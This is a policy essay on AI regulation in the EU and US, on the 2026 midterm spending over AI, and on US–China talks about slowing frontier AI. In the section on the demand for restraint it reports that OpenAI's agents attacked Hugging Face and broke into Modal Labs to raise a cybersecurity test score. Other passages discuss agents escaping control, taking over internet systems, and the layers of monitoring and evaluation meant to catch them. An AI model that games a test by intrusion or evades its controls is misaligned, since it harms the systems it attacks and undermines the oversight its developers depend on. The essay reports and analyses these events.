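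National regulators weren't ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement would be. The German lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the original date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

Critics saw the delay as part of a wider retreat. Niestadt reports that campaign groups disputed the need to change the timetable, and that the European consumer organisation BEUC thought the proposals went far beyond the targeted changes the Commission claimed. The Act did not make standards a condition for the duties to begin, and it let the Commission write its own technical specifications if the standards were late. EU institutions also openly gave competitiveness as a second reason for the delay. The Council called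 the final law a decisive step towards a more competitive Europe, and the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* gave competitiveness as the purpose of the whole simplification programme.

The timeline supports the Commission's claim that some delay was needed. The standards bodies reported their problem seven months before the Omnibus, and Virkkunen had said in June 2025 that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready. The schedule for general-purpose models also fits her explanation. Companies had asked for a pause there too, but the Commission had an approved code of practice that providers could use to comply, and it kept to the schedule.

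The unfinished standards don't explain the rest of the package, such as the weaker duty to train staff, and they don't fully explain the fixed dates. Under the Commission's proposal, the stand-alone duties would have applied from 2 July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed on 2 January that the tools were ready. The adopted law gives companies until December, however early the standards arrive. However, companies can plan for fixed dates, and unfinished standards cannot automatically postpone them.

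American pressure is a less convincing main cause. The general-purpose duties fall most heavily on a few large US developers, so if the Commission had been giving in to Washington, it would probably have delayed those duties first. The high-risk duties affect many more European banks, employers and manufacturers, and European companies and governments had also asked for relief. Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) reported that the EU's two largest economies backed simplification. Elections seem to have mattered little, since the next European Parliament election is not due until 2029, after all the postponed duties begin.

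The delay did not satisfy everyone who wanted weaker rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the delay only gave the EU more time.

### Regulatory competition and lost investment

Regulatory competition is the adjustment of rules by governments to attract or keep business. It can lead each government to drop a rule that all would prefer to keep. Suppose a safety rule is worth 3 to each of two jurisdictions, and a jurisdiction with the rule loses investment worth *L* to one without it.

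| | B keeps the rule | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 3 − *L*, *L* |
| A drops it | *L*, 3 − *L* | 0, 0 |

If *L* is 4, each government does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but the governments are competing for investment instead of military advantage. If *L* is 1, each does better by keeping the rule, even if the other drops it. The argument for loosening therefore depends on how much investment would move, but a government that greatly overestimates *L* will drop the rule even when keeping it would be better.

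*L* may be fairly small for the AI Act because the Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU. A developer that moves to California must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. This protects Europe better than a rule that applies only to local factories. However, companies can still launch products late in Europe or not at all, and investors may prefer start-ups whose home market has fewer rules.

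There is little direct evidence that the Act has driven investment away. According to Draghi's report, American developers had built about 70% of the world's foundation models, the large models on which other AI products run, since 2017. Europe's weakness therefore began before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The high-risk duties have never applied, so only the expectation of them could have deterred investors. Some researchers cited by Niestadt worry that the Act's requirements could slow innovation, while others expect clear rules to increase trust and make companies more confident about using AI.

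The best comparison for the AI Act may be the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones soon afterwards. This makes it reasonable to fear that the AI Act could reduce investment too, but the data law applied to almost every online business at once, and a short-run fall may not last.

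The Commission's own figures suggest modest costs. It estimated that its proposed changes to the Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, less than €1 for each EU resident. More than half of the savings would come from relaxing the duty to train staff, and between €68 million and €204 million from the new timetable. These figures leave out the losses from products that companies might never launch because of the rules, which could be far larger.

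The Commission considered the amendments technical, so it did not carry out a separate impact assessment. EU institutions therefore postponed the high-risk duties, partly for the sake of competitiveness, without an estimate of how much investment the original dates would have cost.

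## AI law and elections in the United States

The United States has no federal law on catastrophic risk from AI. A presidential order dealt with part of that risk from October 2023 to January 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws, which the Trump administration and much of the AI industry have tried to override. Opponents of regulation often cited competition with China. Both they and supporters of regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections.

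### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, to tell the Commerce Department how it was protecting the model from theft and to share the results of its safety tests. The order gave the government no power to block a model. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, because Congress had not passed an AI law.

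A president can issue such an order without Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made "global AI dominance" a goal of US policy, without naming China. The 2024 election therefore led to the end of the reporting rule, although probably few people based their vote on it.

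### California and New York

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and discourage companies from releasing models for others to modify. OpenAI added that rules should be federal for the sake of national security and American competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.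 This was a reason to write a broader bill, whereas the industry had lobbied for no bill. Newsom's message did not mention China, but it did note that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

A year later he signed SB 53, in which Wiener kept the duties to disclose risks and dropped most of the rest. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law.

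| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | yes | no | yes | no |
| Requires a way to shut a model down | yes | no | no | no |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 30% of the cost of computing for training | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

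Both governors accepted duties to disclose dangers but rejected duties to keep dangerous models off the market. The fines are also small. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax bill. The moratorium was an attempt to preempt state laws, or override them with federal law, but it contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Its backers warned of losing the AI race to China.

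Republicans put the proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation in their tax bill because a special budget procedure let them pass that bill without Democratic votes. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* describes early dissent from Republicans, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. State attorneys general from both parties also objected. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

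On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew it would fail. He had negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but she withdrew her support the night before the vote because she wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on AI imitations of musicians' voices. State laws on catastrophic risk seem to have survived largely because the moratorium would also have blocked these more popular laws.

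### Preemption by order and by statute

Trump tried again without Congress on 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365, citing a race with "adversaries" for supremacy in AI. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

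Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The pressure may have prompted the change, which came before any judge had ruled. The original law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring.

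In Congress, preempting state AI laws now requires larger concessions. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

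Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under Trahan's proposal but not under the original bill.

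Industry groups make two arguments for a ceiling. The first is that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and give China an edge (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The second is that inconsistent rules impose costs that weigh most on small businesses, as Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a December debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, so the complaint has some merit for AI products in general. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because the laws in California and New York are similar and apply to a handful of large developers.

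### Spending on the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over these questions in 2026. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, wanted stricter rules and had the backing of Amodei and Anthropic.

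Published totals for spending by AI political groups differ because they count different things. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million, for a total of about $117 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, but includes only House and Senate races. The larger figure probably also includes staff, general advertising and state races, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

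Estimates of Leading the Future's funds vary even more. The group announced commitments of $140 million, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) put its funding at $125 million. Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026) cited an October count of just over $75 million raised. The October count best matches the group's spending of about $54 million and its remaining balance of just over $20 million. The higher figures presumably include pledges not yet paid.

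### The Bores primary and the win rates

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Campaign finance records show a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

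Bores lost, which could discourage other legislators from writing AI laws. But the side that spent less won, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation. The result also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and another major donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the group.

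In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won (85%), with two races uncalled at the time of the count. Public First won 10 of 17 (59%). The comparison is weak evidence of which group had more influence, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats in the general election. For example, a group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each had a 50% chance could expect about 43 winners even if its money changed nothing.

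Leading the Future's most expensive effort in a competitive general election failed. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Winning candidates may not share their backers' views. Leading the Future followed a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry, running advertisements on subjects such as immigration that often did not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules.

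One of the group's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate for supporting American technology in the race to beat China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Trump made the same case nationally, but the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes concluded after the election that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

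### What worried voters

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the next Senate. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. On the same day, voters approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by one widely used count.

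The effect on the vote for Congress is harder to judge. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of respondents in the NBC poll called data centres "crucial" to their choice and 33% called them a "major" factor. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the same combined 56% as concerned with "AI and data centers", a broader subject. Voters can also call many things a major factor, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

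A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 gives the best evidence of what lay behind the hostility. Its authors, writing in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words:

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
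| Distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the 13% who said they distrusted AI could have had a catastrophe in mind, and many of them probably did not. But the question was about buildings, so it drew local answers, and someone who complained about noise may also have feared losing control of AI. Jobs are not on the list, although campaigners in both parties thought fear of losing work had fed the backlash.

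Other polls show broad support for safety rules. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But the question combined AI safety with data security, which is a familiar consumer concern. None of these polls had respondents weigh catastrophe against bills or jobs. Together, they suggest that local and economic concerns influenced more votes than catastrophic risk did, while general distrust of AI made voters receptive to both.

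Laws on data centres are therefore likely to pass more easily than laws on dangerous models. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from some of the energy costs of data centres. Such a bill lets politicians satisfy many angry voters without addressing catastrophic risk. Restrictions on construction might slow AI slightly by limiting computing power, but they don't require anyone to test a model, and companies can build in another state. As with levees and disaster relief, voters can see the data centre and the electricity bill, but not the accident that a safety test prevented.

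### Did elections block protection?

Elections blocked protection in only part of this record. The 2024 election led to the end of Biden's order, and donors tried to make an example of Bores in a primary, where fewer people vote and money can matter more. But elected senators saved the state laws in 2025, and Trahan strengthened her bill after the midterms. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, said after the election that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money, according to a syndicated report that NDTV Profit republished.

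Voters in 2026 showed little sign of punishing restraint towards a rival, unlike the voters in the earlier stag hunt example. Invoking China worked far better for officials and donors in Washington than for candidates on the campaign trail, so rivalry seems to have influenced AI policy mainly through people who already opposed regulation or stood to gain from avoiding it.

### The draft that Politico published

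On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have required developers to publish safety plans and submit to independent evaluations. The Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to suspend a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

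Those numbers match the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, where they determine what companies must disclose. Using them to decide when the government can intervene sets a much higher bar, because officials would have to show that a disaster was imminent. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law.

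Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Wiener, by then running for Congress, thought it did too little for public safety. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of using the last months of a Republican Congress to remove important state laws in exchange for little enforcement.

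Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved that was unrelated to weakening safety. The Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock accepted that a president could abuse shutdown powers against a company he disliked. That concern could justify requiring a court's approval, but not requiring that a catastrophe be imminent.

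Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft lacked some of what the company wanted and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law unless it also limited regulation (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised changes to the sections on state laws, evaluators and blocking models.

### Amodei's plan of 30 November

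Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a much stronger law. It would apply only to frontier companies and would have five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, use or release.
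3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
5. Regulators could stop models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no values for those levels. The plan differs from the October draft on the points that critics had attacked:

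| | October draft | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators |
| Grounds for stopping it | Imminent risk of a defined catastrophe | Unacceptable risk, or safety that lags behind capability |
| Evaluators | Registered, with no common licensing standard | Government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| State laws | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incidents | Free to go further in most areas |

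Amodei rejected a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China so that American companies could develop AI more slowly.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, considered the waiting period too short. Suppose AI could produce a much stronger successor every 60 days. If all work on the next model stopped during a 90-day wait, each generation would take 150 days, and a company would complete about 2.4 a year instead of six. The slowdown would be smaller if engineers kept working with older models during the wait. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

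Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, raised the more basic objection that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so official approval might only make a reckless company look safe. Bullock liked much of the essay but pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). He suggested that Congress write the law Amodei described and see whether Anthropic supported it.

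David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, objected from the other direction. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to keep out competitors who could not afford to comply. He had said that China would win if the United States adopted earlier proposals for testing before release, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

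Limiting the law to frontier companies answers much of the complaint about start-ups. Anthropic's framework from June would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Sacks also worried about the many small models that businesses customise for their own use (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Lawmakers could exempt most of those, but some may be dangerous, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047, so a rule light enough for every small developer will probably miss some of the risk.

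### Prospects in the new Congress

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Members of both parties support bills that would make frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Democrats have not settled who will lead work on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special AI committee, but that some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because they would lose authority.

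The Senate's rules and the president's veto are larger obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. He cannot run again, so voters have little direct influence over him, but Republicans who face election in 2028 may be less willing to defend his position.

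Republicans who want to override state laws will also need 60 votes in the Senate, plus a majority in a House that Democrats control, so states may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and they gained full control of six more state governments in November.

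## The United States, China and a slowdown in frontier AI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed slower development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. President Trump refused to slow down and said that only China would be happy if the United States did. The two countries have since agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to limit how quickly its companies build more capable models.

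### The demand for restraint

AI companies worried mainly that their models were doing more and more of the work of building the next models, and that some had started to act in ways nobody intended. Anthropic raised the first worry in June 2026, when it called for a global agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The second became harder to dismiss on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had also broken into another company, Modal Labs, to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

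A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and legal tools for controlling how fast AI automates its own development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary, but did not ask for one immediately.

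In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should already be slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

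His plan had three steps. First, companies would let in outside evaluators, as in the law he proposed two months later. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

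The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the protections the co-founder wanted so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. They included limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker restraint, because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

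### The answer from Washington

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China", quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Vice-president JD Vance spoke of an arms race with China and said the companies' pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

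The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'* also reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks told the companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves, and thought China "very unlikely" to join a global agreement.

These replies combine two objections, that the danger is a hoax and that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. If the danger is a hoax, the United States has no reason to slow down even without rivals. If the danger is real, it might slow down once it had enough assurance that China would too. Trump made both arguments and an economic one, writing "Don't kill the Golden Goose" about an AI boom that has produced a large share of American economic growth in his second term.

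Trump did accept voluntary safety measures. On 29 September six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and none of these measures limits the speed of development.

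### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither country wanted to give that decision to a machine. It included no way to verify compliance.

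Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their May meeting in Beijing created boards to manage trade and investment. AI became more prominent before their September summit in Washington. Officials discussed it during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

The summit produced two agreements on AI, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. One set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The other was to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. An agent that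 escaped from a Chinese company and broke into an American hospital's computers would presumably count, but a model that only showed in a test that it could do so might not.

Such a channel could still prevent a war. Some security specialists worry that a rogue agent might attack another country's computers and that that country's government would mistake this for a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). A prompt call might prevent retaliation, but it would not make an agent less likely to escape in the first place.

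In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel seemed less advanced by the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes only an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, and says its scope and operation were still unclear. Neither that article nor the report on the meeting in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) mentions a session of the dialogue, so it is uncertain whether the exchange due that month took place.

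Neither government has accepted a cap on computing power, a minimum delay before release, or foreign inspection of its AI companies. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also opposed sharing much with China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

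### Export controls

Both governments were tightening their control of AI technology while they discussed safety. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules to restrict this remote access. China threatened countermeasures the next day.

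The dispute had intensified in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the best American ones. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government disputed the allegations.

China also wants to protect some of its technology. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. It would therefore affect American developers much less than the chip controls affect Chinese ones.

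Export controls make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing. They lengthen the American lead, which makes restraint safer for the United States, and Amodei wants to keep them for that reason. But China would be agreeing to slow down while behind and short of chips, so a mutual slowdown could prolong its disadvantage. Offering to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint might solve that problem, but it would remove the protection that makes restraint acceptable to many Americans.

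### What Chinese officials say

Xi has called several times for humans to keep control of AI, including at the White House in September and in Shenzhen. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Because the journal is authoritative, the essay's publication suggests that at least part of the leadership takes the danger seriously.

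Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, calling it "fearmongering" and accusing American companies of "malicious competition". Amodei has long supported chip controls and did so again in the essay, so the officials had reason to suspect a plan to preserve American dominance. One of China's own worries about American AI is that other countries could use the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model against it.

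Trump said in September that Xi did not intend to do anything to limit the race, according to Ynetnews' *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*. This is weak evidence of Chinese policy, because Trump was arguing against limits at the time. Xi's statements support cooperation on safety in general terms but leave open whether China would accept a limit on its companies, and no American president has made him an offer that would test this.

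### Would slowing down lose the race?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, concluded that the United States could slow down on its own and probably stay ahead, because Chinese companies rely partly on American progress for their own. Opponents of a slowdown assume instead that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed and overtake their American rivals.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch measures from public releases, so ChinaTalk's writer adds about two months for the time American companies hold their strongest models before releasing them.

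The gap would probably be larger if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors. On past trends, this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, although there is little direct evidence for that number.

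ChinaTalk's writer suspects that following the leader helps somewhat more than this, because distillation is only one way to do it. Companies a few months behind can also buy training data for much less than the leaders paid and use methods that others have already proved, and some steal secrets. Overall, the writer estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

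#### Limits on computing power

The US government could slow development by limiting the computing power that companies use to build new models. This would reduce the American lead over China, but less than it might seem, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last.

A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling matters equally, the Institute for Progress's figures make each one worth roughly 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The table shows the American lead in months under two assumptions about what Chinese companies gain from following. One is that they always recover half of the lead, and the other is that they always recover 6.5 months.

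| Computing power the US keeps | Ratio to China's | Lead without following | Lead if China recovers half | Lead if China recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

The United States would stay ahead in either case if it gave up half of its computing power, but might not if it gave up three-quarters. A longer slowdown could also shrink the lead, because China would catch up by another 3.25 months each time it doubled its own computing power while the American total stayed fixed. ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would take a "chunk" out of the lead without eliminating it therefore holds more clearly for a moderate cap that lasts a year or two than for a severe or permanent one.

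#### Delays before release

Governments could instead make companies test new models for longer before releasing them. American companies would keep developing models at the same speed, but Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new American models to learn from.

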